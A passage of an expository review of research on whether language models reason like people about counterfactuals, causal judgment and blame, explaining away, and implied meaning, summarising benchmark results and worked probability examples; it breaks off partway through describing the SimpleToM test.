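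The strongest models now do well on the older, more formal tests. *CounterBench* (Lin et al., 2025), which sets problems with specified causes and a definite answer, found that models at the time did little better than chance, though a prompt that guided them through the problem in stages helped a great deal. In 2026, six frontier models scored between 77% and 86% on the same test. They scored about 90% or more on IfQA, a 2023 test of questions that contain a false premise and have short factual answers. Some of the improvement could come from contamination, because both tests were public before these models came out.

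These newer figures come from *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which also introduced a harder test called WhatIfBench. Its 220 questions have no single right answer and are of the kind "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?" The researchers adapted them from websites where people discuss hypotheticals, including an alternate history forum. Just over half are about science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society.

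OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the answers in two ways:

1. It split each answer into separate claims and listed the causal links between them. It then checked whether the answer explicitly supported each link. The causal score is the percentage of links that passed.
2. It marked the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it kept to the premise and covered the main mechanisms. The content score is the average mark, converted to a scale with a maximum of 100.

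The final score is the average of the two.

| Model | Causal score | Content score | Final score | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 83.57% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 79.97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 78.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 85.71% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 76.74% |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 80.00% |

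Wang and colleagues also examined the weak answers, those that scored below 60. GPT-5.5 departed from the premise and relied on real-world facts in 14.5% of its weak answers, and the other models did so in 30% to 39% of theirs. In every model, a missing or unsupported causal step was more common, appearing in 49% to 70% of weak answers.

The grading seems reasonably reliable. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, it ranked the six models in the same order, and their final scores changed by only 0.63 points on average. The final scores GPT-5.4 gave correlated at 0.83 with those from human graders, whose scores correlated at 0.94 with each other. Restating the question earned about 6 points, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers made little difference to its score.

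It is less certain what the scores measure. The causal score depends on whether an answer spells out its causal links, not on whether they are true. The grader was instructed to reject links by default, including those that readers would fill in from common knowledge. The models were not told this and were instructed only to give a careful and direct answer. Prompting GPT-5.5 for causal reasoning raised its final score to 67.25.

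The test may also measure general ability more than counterfactual reasoning. Its ranking of the six models correlated at 0.94 with their ranking on a broad index of AI capability, the same correlation as between two rankings of six that differ only in the order of two neighbours. Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, since the older tests agreed much less with the index. However, such close agreement means that the test does little to distinguish counterfactual reasoning from general ability, at least among these models.

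Nobody seems to have published WhatIfBench scores for newer systems such as GPT-6. More importantly, people graded some of the answers but did not write any, so there is no human score for comparison. Historians and engineers also skip causal steps when they answer a question directly, and a grader this strict would mark them down for it. Until some of them answer the same questions under the same instructions, we cannot tell from GPT-5.5's score of 65 whether it reasons from false premises worse than people do.

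## When models judge causes and blame as people do, do they reason as people do?

People often think about counterfactuals, or how things could have gone otherwise, without being asked to. One family of psychological theories holds that they do this when deciding what caused a fire or who is to blame for a failure. Some of these theories are exact enough to predict numerical ratings, so researchers can check whether the formula that best describes people's judgments also describes a language model's. This tests more directly than comparing answers whether the model and people use the same computation.

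### Imagining how things might have gone

When lightning strikes a dead tree and a forest burns down, people say that the lightning caused the fire. But the fire would not have happened without oxygen either, so asking what would have happened without each factor does not explain why people choose the lightning. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) proposes that people imagine several alternatives that are likely and close to what happened, and treat a factor as a cause to the extent that it is correlated with the outcome across those alternatives. Oxygen is present whether or not there is a fire, so its correlation with fire is low.

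Suppose Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both are coloured. One ball in ten is coloured in the first box, and four in ten in the second. She draws two coloured balls. Under the theory, people imagine an alternative by copying each draw from what happened with a fixed probability and otherwise drawing again at random. A copying probability of 0.73 fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments best. With that value, the first ball is coloured in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 76% of the alternatives and the second in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4 ≈ 84%. The correlation with winning is about 0.75 for the first draw and 0.58 for the second, so the theory predicts people will say that Alice won because of the first, less likely draw.

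One pair of experiments tested whether the alternatives people imagine stay close to the facts. A player drew one ball from each of three urns, in which 1, 10 and 19 of the 20 balls were coloured, and needed two coloured balls to win. When all three balls were coloured, people rated the draw from the urn with 10 coloured balls as the most important cause. When the ball from the urn with 19 was black, they rated the draw from the urn with 1 above the draw from the urn with 10. The odds and the rules were the same both times, so the reversal must come from the balls actually drawn.

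Quillien and Lucas do not claim that people run through samples in their heads. People could reach the same judgments another way, just as one can calculate a probability from an equation instead of by simulation. A formula that fits people's judgments therefore describes what they compute better than how they compute it, and the same is true of a formula that fits a language model's judgments.

### Two people and a heavy box

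Xiang and colleagues used this approach to study blame and credit. In their imaginary game show, two contestants try to lift a box together. Each contestant's strength, from 1 to 10, is the greatest force they can exert, and their effort is the percentage of that strength they use. They lift the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

In an invented example, A and B together fail to lift a box of weight 8. A has a strength of 10 and uses 30% of it, while B has a strength of 4 and uses 75% of it, so each exerts a force of 3. One could blame them equally because they contributed equally, or blame A more because A made less effort and could have lifted the box by trying harder.

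The counterfactual formulas in the study measure how easily each contestant could have changed the outcome. After a failure, they calculate the share of higher effort levels, in steps of one percentage point, that would have led to success with the partner's effort unchanged. A has 70 higher levels, from 31% to 100%. A needed to exert a force of 5, which takes at least 50% effort, so 51 of the 70 levels would have succeeded. A's probability of changing the outcome is therefore 51/70, or about 0.73. B's is 0, because even at full effort B would exert a force of only 4, for a total of 7.

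The table shows how much blame each of the seven formulas assigns, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Formula | What it measures | Blame for A | Blame for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | How little force the contestant exerted | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strength | How strong the contestant is | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Effort | How little the contestant tried | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Own counterfactual | How easily the contestant could have changed the outcome | 0.73 | 0.00 |
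| Partner's counterfactual | How unlikely the partner was to change it | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Both counterfactuals | Average of the two above | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Combined | Average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.78 | 0.19 |

The combined formula assigns A about four times as much blame as B. None of the formulas has any adjustable numbers, so a good fit cannot come from tuning.

Xiang and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 55 scenarios in which the two contestants had the same strength, the same effort or the same force. They calculated each model's ratings from its token probabilities and compared them with people's ratings from an earlier experiment. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for successes but only 0.46 for failures. The correlations were 0.79 and 0.20 for GPT-4o, and 0.89 and −0.11 for GPT-4o mini.

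The combined formula fitted people best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Force fitted all three language models best across failures and successes combined. The matched pairs also show this difference. When two contestants had tried equally hard, people blamed them about equally, but the models blamed the weaker one more. When both had exerted the same force, the models blamed them about equally, but people blamed the stronger one, who had held back.

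In a second experiment, people and language models judged how large a bonus each contestant should get. People's answers now followed effort alone (0.98 for failures and 0.97 for successes), so people treat reward and responsibility somewhat differently. Force again fitted the language models' answers best.

### Why successes are a weak test

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, repeated the responsibility experiment with ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table shows how well the force formula and the combined formula fitted each model.

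| Language model | Failures: force | Failures: combined | Successes: force | Successes: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
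| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Larger models generally agreed more with people about failures, but force still fit most of these models' judgments better than the combined formula did. Qwen2.5 7B tended to give high ratings to whoever exerted more force, whether the question was about credit or blame, so its ratings may not reflect what blame means in this task.

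Xiang and colleagues suggest that language models may be better at imagining how a success could have failed than how a failure could have succeeded. A simpler explanation is that the models only compare the contestants' forces, which after a success usually ranks the two contestants in the same order as imagining alternatives would. After a success, the counterfactual formulas consider only forces between zero and the force actually exerted, so the contestant's full strength makes no difference. Suppose the box weighs 6 and the contestants exert forces of 5 and 2. The first would have caused a failure by exerting less than 4, which covers 80% of the lower levels. The second would have had to exert less than 1, which covers 50%. Apart from rounding, the contestant who exerts more force always scores at least as high on this measure.

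After a failure, the imagined force ranges up to the contestant's full strength, and the two formulas can disagree, as they do about A and B. After a success, their fits differ by no more than 0.05 for nine of the ten models. GPT-4's correlation of 0.90 with people comes from these successes, which give the least evidence of how it reached its answers.

Force is also only the best fit among the seven formulas the researchers tried. Its correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4's ratings of failures means that it accounts for about half of the variation in them, whereas the combined formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in people's ratings. GPT-4 may have followed some other rule that nobody has written down yet.

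### Why force?

Xiang and colleagues offer several explanations. Effort shows that a person wants to contribute and will probably improve, which matters to people who may have to work together again. Internet text may instead emphasise results. The models may also be poor at counterfactual reasoning or fail to identify it as relevant here.

The prompts stated each contestant's force and effort, so the models did not choose force over effort to avoid a calculation. The counterfactual part does require a calculation, and the models had to give a number without writing anything out first. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier. A current reasoning model might well work out that A could have lifted the box, but it would not necessarily blame A more as a result.

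Models can sometimes answer counterfactual questions when asked directly. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested them on diagrams of neurons that make each other fire or stop each other from firing, a standard tool in philosophical arguments about causation. On one set of nine diagrams, 20 of 25 answers were correct, and in those answers the models kept everything before the imagined change as it was. The test was small, but it suggests that a model could base its judgments of blame on force even though it can work out what would have happened otherwise.

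Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, looked for the basis of such judgments inside five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on stories about people who cause harm, such as a platoon leader who orders a strike on an abandoned building despite knowing that workers are inside. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect five features of a story from a model's internal activity, including whether the person acted deliberately, had a duty to prevent the harm and could have prevented it. They then shifted the activity in the direction associated with each feature and checked whether the blame the model assigned rose or fell as psychological theories predict.

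Shifting the activity that represents deliberate action or duty changed the judgments as predicted in all five models. Shifting the feature for whether the person could have prevented the harm, which is the closest to the counterfactual in the box-lifting task, had the fewest reliable effects. This fits the finding that models neglect what people could have done, but the classifier may also have found the wrong direction for that feature.

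In a separate comparison of 32 models, Grok 4.3 agreed with human experts most often, giving exactly the same answer on a four-point scale from "no" to "high" for 58% of the questions. Yu and colleagues kept only questions on which their two experts agreed, so disagreement between the experts cannot explain the other 42%.

### Two causes and one effect

Models ignored counterfactuals in the box-lifting task, but in another well-studied task they differ from people by following the rules of probability more closely. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave four models 11 questions that 48 university students had answered for a 2017 study. In one version, the reader learns that living in cities and having little interest in religion each help people to rise in society. The questions give some facts about a society and ask how likely another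 is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

If a society has high mobility, learning that it is urban should make low interest in religion less likely, because its cities may already explain the mobility. Psychologists call this explaining away. As an invented example, suppose that urbanization and low interest in religion are each present in half of all societies, that each produces high mobility 80% of the time, and that nothing else produces it. If a mobile society is not urban, the probability of low interest in religion is 1. If it is urban, mobility has a probability of 0.96 with both causes and 0.80 with urbanization alone, so the probability of low interest in religion is 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55. The difference is 0.45, compared with only about 0.09 in people's answers.

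People also tended to say that one cause made the other more likely when they knew nothing about the effect, although the two causes were supposed to be independent.

When GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were told that one cause of an effect was present, they judged the other cause less likely. This is called explaining away, and they did it more strongly than people. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated each cause as a reason to expect the other. Later models mostly resemble GPT-4o and Claude. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found that 27 of 30 systems explained away, 24 of them more strongly than people. OpenAI's o3 explained away very strongly and treated the causes as fully independent.

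Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, then replaced the meaningful words with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" and added irrelevant sentences to some prompts. These changes affected many models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers barely changed. Many of the other models were steadier when they wrote out their reasoning. Nobody tested people on the altered prompts.

These results count against the simplest version of the imitation hypothesis, because a system that reproduced people's usual answers should also have reproduced their mistakes. The results with random strings show that the better models did not depend on training text about cities or religion. But the models could have learned a routine for problems with two causes from probability textbooks, which are also human writing. If that routine works for any pair of causes, using it is a form of inference,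 even if the students used a different method.

It is also unclear how much of the human pattern is a mistake, because the stories do not rule out other causes of mobility. Suppose each stated cause works only half the time, and unmentioned causes produce mobility 30% of the time. The same calculation then gives 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.30) ≈ 0.68 for a society that is not urban and 0.825 / (0.825 + 0.65) ≈ 0.56 for one that is. The difference is 0.12, close to the difference in people's answers. Dettki and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to every set of answers and found that most models gave the stated causes more weight, and unmentioned causes less, than people did. They acknowledge that neither people nor models were told whether to consider unmentioned causes. The two groups may therefore have been answering slightly different questions. However, unmentioned causes of mobility would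 not explain why people treated the two stated causes as connected.

Despite these differences, the answers of the models that agreed best with people had a correlation of about 0.85 with people's answers. Much of that agreement probably comes from easy judgments, such as recognizing that an effect is more likely when both its causes are present. High correlations on familiar moral scenarios hid a similar difference between models and people, which appeared when the scenarios were reworded.

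### A shared double standard

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios in which the evidence did not show that a treatment worked. For example, 60 of 80 treated patients might recover and 15 of 20 untreated ones, which is 75% in both groups. All the models inferred effects that the evidence did not support, and the paper takes this as a sign that they reproduce causal language without understanding it. But people are prone to the same illusion even though they understand causes, so the error alone does not show that models lack understanding. The shared mistake may even make it seem more likely that models reason as people do, since there are many ways to be wrong.

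Vitali and Banaji report another shared fault, which they call Bayesian hypocrisy. In their main experiment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimated whether a man or a woman at an airline was the pilot, before and after being told that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, the models read that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for how intelligent, accurate, fair and just it was.

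People who had done the same tasks gave median ratings of 3 to 4. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models, like people, condemn others for the kind of statistical reasoning they have just used themselves.

However, the models' own estimates suggest that Person X is wrong. In the earlier hospital task, they almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has performed surgery and is either a doctor or a nurse must be a doctor, so the man and the woman are equally likely to be one. Many people thought that some nurses do perform surgery. Suppose half the men and a quarter of the women are doctors, and that 60% of doctors and 6% of nurses perform surgery. (The figures are invented.) Then the probability that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor is

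0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.91 for the man,

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.06) ≈ 0.77 for the woman.

Someone who accepts figures like these should agree with Person X, unless they think that no nurse performs surgery, however many more men than women are doctors. The models' low ratings for accuracy are therefore consistent with their answers about nurses. The arithmetic doesn't explain their low ratings for fairness, though one could think it unfair to doubt that a woman is a doctor when the evidence shows that she is.

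The models were not fully consistent. They almost always said that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so anyone who did had to be the pilot. But after learning that someone had spoken to air traffic control, GPT-4o put the probability that this person was the pilot below 95% in about a quarter of its estimates. Vitali and Banaji argue that the contradiction matters whatever produced it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to trust the models, but it doesn't show that they reason by the same process as people.

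The models differed from people in the details of the bias, which are better evidence about the process. People condemned Person X less when the job was butcher or firefighter, and not significantly when it was construction worker. Both models condemned the statement strongly for all three jobs. People often called Person X "sexist", whereas the models more often used words like "gender" and "outdated". When sharing out a small sum of money, people gave less to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor than to one who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be. Claude did the same, giving 0 cents instead of 15, but GPT-4o gave about 14 or 15 cents either way. A learned habit of objecting to generalisations about gender would explain the models' uniform disapproval at least as well as a human-like conflict between statistics and fairness.

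### Is a different rule still inference?

A model that blames people according to force does not reason about blame as most adults do, but it may still be judging causes. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that to cause something is to produce it, for example by pushing or lifting, and on that view force is the natural thing to measure. Xiang and colleagues also cite research in which young children gave larger rewards to whoever had produced more. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward argues that picking out one cause as the important one is only one of many kinds of causal judgment, and that no single concept of cause lies behind them all. If so, a model could understand causes without using the human formula for blame.

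This makes comparing how well rival formulas fit a less decisive test than it seemed. If a counterfactual formula had fitted the language models' ratings best, that would have been good evidence that the models take account of what could have happened. The success of the force formula is harder to interpret because the prompt states each contestant's force. A model that understands that the two forces together produce the lift would give the same ratings as one that has learned to associate large numbers with credit and small ones with blame.

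A better test would change only the weight of the box and leave the force out of the prompt, so that the model has to work it out from strength and effort. If the box weighs 10 instead of 8, A and B each still exert a force of 3, so the force formula leaves their blame unchanged. But A would now need an effort of 70% to lift the box, which reduces A's probability of changing the outcome from 0.73 to 0.44. Under the combined formula, the gap between A's blame and B's then narrows from 0.59 to 0.45. A model whose ratings shift in this way is using the weight of the box, which matters only when considering whether the lift could have succeeded.

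## Do models work out what a speaker meant?

Understanding a speaker can involve asking what she could have said, just as judging blame can involve asking what a person could have done. Suppose the host of a party walks through every room and reports, "Some of the guests left." Most listeners conclude that not all of them did, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had left. They can reach that conclusion by asking what the host would have said in that case. Answering this counterfactual question also requires theory of mind, because the answer depends on what she knows and wants.

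### From "some" to "not all"

The philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of inference in 1975. He assumed that speakers normally cooperate, which means saying what they believe and giving as much information as the listener needs. A listener can then reason as follows:

1. The host said that some of the guests left.
2. If she had known that all of them left, she would have said "all", which is just as short and more informative.
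3. So she does not know that all of them left.
4. She has been through every room, so she would know if they had.
5. So some guests are still there.

Linguists call the conclusion an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating it. This one is a scalar implicature, because it depends on a stronger word on the same scale. The host can cancel it without contradicting herself by adding "in fact, they all did".

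The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. If *u* is what the speaker says and *s* is how things are, the model has three parts (∝ means "in proportion to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1):

- **Literal listener:** L<sub>0</sub>(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) if *u* is true in *s*, and 0 otherwise.
- **Speaker:** S<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *s*) ∝ L<sub>0</sub>(*s* | *u*)<sup>α</sup>, where α is how strongly she prefers informative wording.
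- **Pragmatic listener:** L<sub>1</sub>(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) × S<sub>1</sub>(*u* | *s*).

Suppose that the host can say only "some" or "all", that α is 1, and that before she speaks it is equally likely that only some guests left and that all did. "Some" is true either way, so a literal listener who hears it stays at 0.5. "All" would take him to certainty. If everyone left, the speaker therefore prefers "all" to "some" by 1 to 0.5, and says "some" only a third of the time. If only some left, she always says "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of

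(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75.

With a speaker who cares more about being informative (α = 4), the figure rises to 0.94.

Now suppose the listener knows that the host saw several guests leave but could not see the garden, where others may have stayed. The host can't truthfully say "all" whether or not everyone left, so she says "some" with probability 1 in both cases, and the listener's probability for "not all" stays at 0.5. The fourth step of Grice's argument fails here, even though the host's words are the same.

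### The same reading from habit

A language model could get from "some" to "not all" without any of these steps. People who write "some" often go on to mention the others, so a model could learn a fixed link between the two expressions. Linguistics textbooks also state the link outright. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies other word scales, warns that testing only "some" and "all" may overestimate what models can do.

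A model may not even need the word "some" to give the "not all" answer. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) used remarks from recorded telephone conversations, such as "Some places nail them for tax". People accepted the "not all" reading of all 46 such remarks. Asked only whether the "not all" statement was true, without the remark, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still gave the expected answer every time. Few things are true of all places, so the statement is a good guess even without the remark. In the party example, if "not all" had a probability of 0.95 beforehand, hearing "some" would raise it only to 0.98, so a listener who reasons about the speaker would give the same answer as one who ignores her.

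Models did worse on conversational remarks that imply something less predictable. On 50 of these, people recognised 78% of the implied claims and the best model recognised 60%. A second remark then cancelled or weakened the implied claim. People both recognised the claim and became less confident of it in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning switched on.

Changing what the speaker knows is a more direct test, because a model answering from habit would give the same answer whether the host had checked every room or couldn't see the garden. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) notes that tests of implied meaning rarely examine the speaker's knowledge directly. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It uses 50 scenarios in which a speaker had checked either everything or only part. A panel of annotators read 24 of them and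 judged "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and acceptable whenever she hadn't.

Most models made little use of the difference. With reasoning on, the gap between the two kinds of scenario was only 4.2 percentage points for Qwen3-32B. But OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b showed a gap of 84 points at its low reasoning setting and 62.5 at its high one. A fixed link between "some" and "not all" cannot produce such a gap. The model might have learned a broader rule about speakers who have seen everything, but that rule would already take into account what the speaker knows, which the fixed link does not.

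### Human-like mistakes in 2022

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) compared the mistakes that people and seven models made on seven kinds of language use, including irony, metaphor and indirect requests. In one item, a woman sees her husband Nate leaving, points to a full garbage bag and asks him whether he is going out. The options include the intended meaning (she wants him to take the garbage out), the literal one (she wants to know his plans) and distractors that only share words or associations with the story. The researchers put the options in five different orders and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the option numbers with the choices of 374 people.

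The smallest models scored at chance. The best, Flan-T5 XL and OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored close to people on some tasks but poorly on humour, irony and deliberately unhelpful replies. When these two models were wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning, as people do. A model that only matched words would have chosen the distractors more often. Removing the story lowered scores in similar ways for models and people, most of all on irony.

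However, the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers shuffled the words of the story into a random order. People were not tested on the shuffled stories, but the result suggests that the models could often find the intended meaning without following who did what. Hu and colleagues left open whether the models had some form of theory of mind or relied on simpler cues. Tsvilodub and colleagues later found evidence that newer models use shared machinery for theory of mind and implied meaning, which slightly favours the first explanation for those models.

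### Mown lawns and pizza

Conditional sentences are a useful test because people draw different conclusions from the same word, "if". "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" suggests that he gets the money only if he mows it, since a speaker who meant to pay him anyway would have had no reason to mention the lawn. In "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", John's hunger doesn't affect whether the pizza is there, so a listener needs another explanation for the "if", such as that the pizza matters only if he is hungry. Philosophers call sentences like the second one biscuit conditionals, after an example by J. L. Austin.

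In classical logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false. If Paul has not mowed the lawn, the sentence about him therefore leaves open whether he got the money. If John is not hungry, the sentence about him leaves open whether there is pizza.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such sentences to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In the critical items, the condition was not met in the story, and the question was either whether Paul got the money or whether there was pizza. They counted "no" as correct for the money and "yes" for the pizza. The table shows how often people and three of the models gave these answers.

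| Who answered | No money for Paul | Pizza in the oven |
|---|---|---|
| People | over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Falcon 7B | 5.6% | 47.2% |

Twelve models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-v3.1 and three Claude models, kept to strict logic for both kinds of sentence. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 Fast and Kimi K2, treated every "if" as "only if". This rule gives the human answer about Paul but implies that there is no pizza. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 reasoning plus varied more, sometimes reading "if" as "only if" in sentences like Paul's but generally avoiding the biscuit reading. Falcon 7B tended to say yes to everything. Whether a model was open or had been trained to reason did not predict its score.

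Llama's answers to the pizza sentences show that it applied one rule throughout, so its near-perfect score on sentences like Paul's isn't evidence that it inferred what the speaker meant. Morosi and colleagues conclude that the models handle literal meaning well but not the inferences people add to it. This conclusion fits the eight "only if" models better than the twelve logical ones. A model that says one can't tell whether Paul was paid has made no logical mistake, and it may recognise what the speaker probably meant without treating it as established. GPT-4 was similarly cautious about the faux pas stories until researchers asked which answer was more likely, and asking the same question would help here.

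The contrast between rigid models and flexible people is also less certain than it looks. Each person answered only three critical items of each kind, and the 57% average could come from people who switch between readings or from a mix of people who always take the biscuit reading and people who never do. The researchers collected the models' answers in October and November 2025, so the results do not cover models from late 2026.

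### Readings that models consider and drop

Some models reach the implied meaning and then abandon it. Kou and colleagues asked reasoning models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. They cut off the written reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately. Qwen3-8B answered yes 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. In about two thirds of individual runs, it gave the "not all" reading at some early point and the literal one at the end. The model typically writes that "some" is compatible with "all" and treats the logical meaning as decisive.

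More reasoning made 30 of 40 open reasoning models more literal about "some", "or" or both. GPT-5 also became more literal, but DeepSeek-V4 became less literal about "some". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direction of the change depended on the question's format. More reasoning generally did not make models worse at interpreting indirect answers, and it made several better. The tendency to read literally therefore seems to apply particularly to logical words, perhaps because they are so common in training on logic and mathematics.

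### Training models to ask what else the speaker could have said

If models fail because they don't compare what a speaker said with what she could have said, training them to do so should help. Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tested this with a method in which a model produces its own training material. For Qwen3-14B, it worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 6,000 short situations, each with a question about an implied meaning and an answer. The researchers kept the half that the model itself rated most highly.
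2. The model answered these questions with instructions to consider what the speaker would probably have said if they had meant something else.
3. The original model judged the answers, and 2,816 passed.
4. The researchers trained the model on nearly all of these responses without the instructions, so that it would learn to reason this way unprompted.
5. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, with the original model's judgments as part of the reward.

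In a check of 100 answers, the judge's verdicts matched human ones 80% of the time. Park and colleagues also trained a control model in the same way, except that its instructions asked it to use the context but did not mention what else the speaker could have said. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests not used in training.

| Test | Before training | Control training | PragReST | People |
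|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (questions from Hu and colleagues' study) | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| LUDWIG (indirect yes-or-no answers) | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA (phrases that stand for something else, as when a waiter calls a customer "the ham sandwich") | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The average gain was 5.5 points, but the control training alone produced 3.0, so comparing alternatives accounts for less than half of the improvement. On PragMega, where each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points, it added only 1.2 points. The extra gain is more convincing because it appeared on all three tests and on a fourth with open-ended answers.

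The model also improved on test formats it had not trained on. The same method raised the average score of Gemma-4-E4B by 5.3 points and that of gpt-oss-20b by 6.7. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed about the same. All the tests were in English.

The changes in the models' errors are more informative about the inference itself. On PragMega, cases in which the Qwen3 models missed the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15. But the models drew conclusions that the context didn't support at least as often as before. The training seems to have taught them to think of alternatives without teaching them to check whether the situation justifies the conclusion. The example of the host who could not see the garden requires that check, but none of the tests varied what the speaker knew.

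### Missing, or present but unused?

PragReST may only have brought out an ability the models already had, which was to compare alternatives, something they rarely did unless asked. No person labelled the training examples and no stronger model supplied the reasoning, so each model must have been able to write sound explanations when told how. The control results also suggest this, because practice with implied meanings produced more than half of the gain without any mention of alternatives.

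But the researchers' instructions outline Grice's argument. They may have supplied the plan while the model supplied the individual steps, in which case the model lacked part of the ability. One could test this by running the untrained model many times without the instructions and looking for this kind of reasoning. If it appears in, say, one answer in ten, the training probably made an existing method more common. If it never appears, the training probably taught the model to combine skills it had not combined before.

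Kou and colleagues' results are better evidence that a model had an ability it wasn't using. When they took Qwen3-8B's answer after 128 tokens of reasoning, its accuracy on questions about what speakers mean by "some" and "or" rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, without any further training. They also found that further training can suppress the reading of "some" as "not all". The base version of OLMo 3 chose that reading 75.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for the version trained on written reasoning.

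However, the model may have had only the "not all" reading, without the inference behind it. An early "not all" could come from a learned association with "some", which later reasoning then overrules. Recovering that answer would make the model's answers more human-like without showing that it had considered the speaker. The host in the garden example could distinguish the two here as well. A model that has learned or recovered the inference should answer "not all" when the host has checked every room and withhold that answer when she hasn't, while a model with a stronger association will give it both times.

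## Do models use what they infer about others when they act?

Most of the tests so far measure what a model says about others, not whether it acts on what it infers. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They found that prominent open models of the time were much better at predicting than at adapting. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of an opponent who plays only rock in rock-paper-scissors. A person who notices this will play paper, but a model might correctly predict rock and still play scissors.

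Functional grounding requires a system's internal states to guide what it does as well as what it says. If a model reports that John thinks the book is in the box, but doesn't warn him that it isn't when its task is to save him a wasted trip, its representation of his belief is guiding only what it says. Successful action doesn't prove that a model inferred what others believe, either. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026), which tests models on tasks such as scheduling meetings, points out that a plan can happen to suit several people even if the model hasn't worked out what each of them knows.

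### The mouldy Pringles

The gap between stating a belief and applying it became well known through Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. They used language models to write two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

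- Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report them?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

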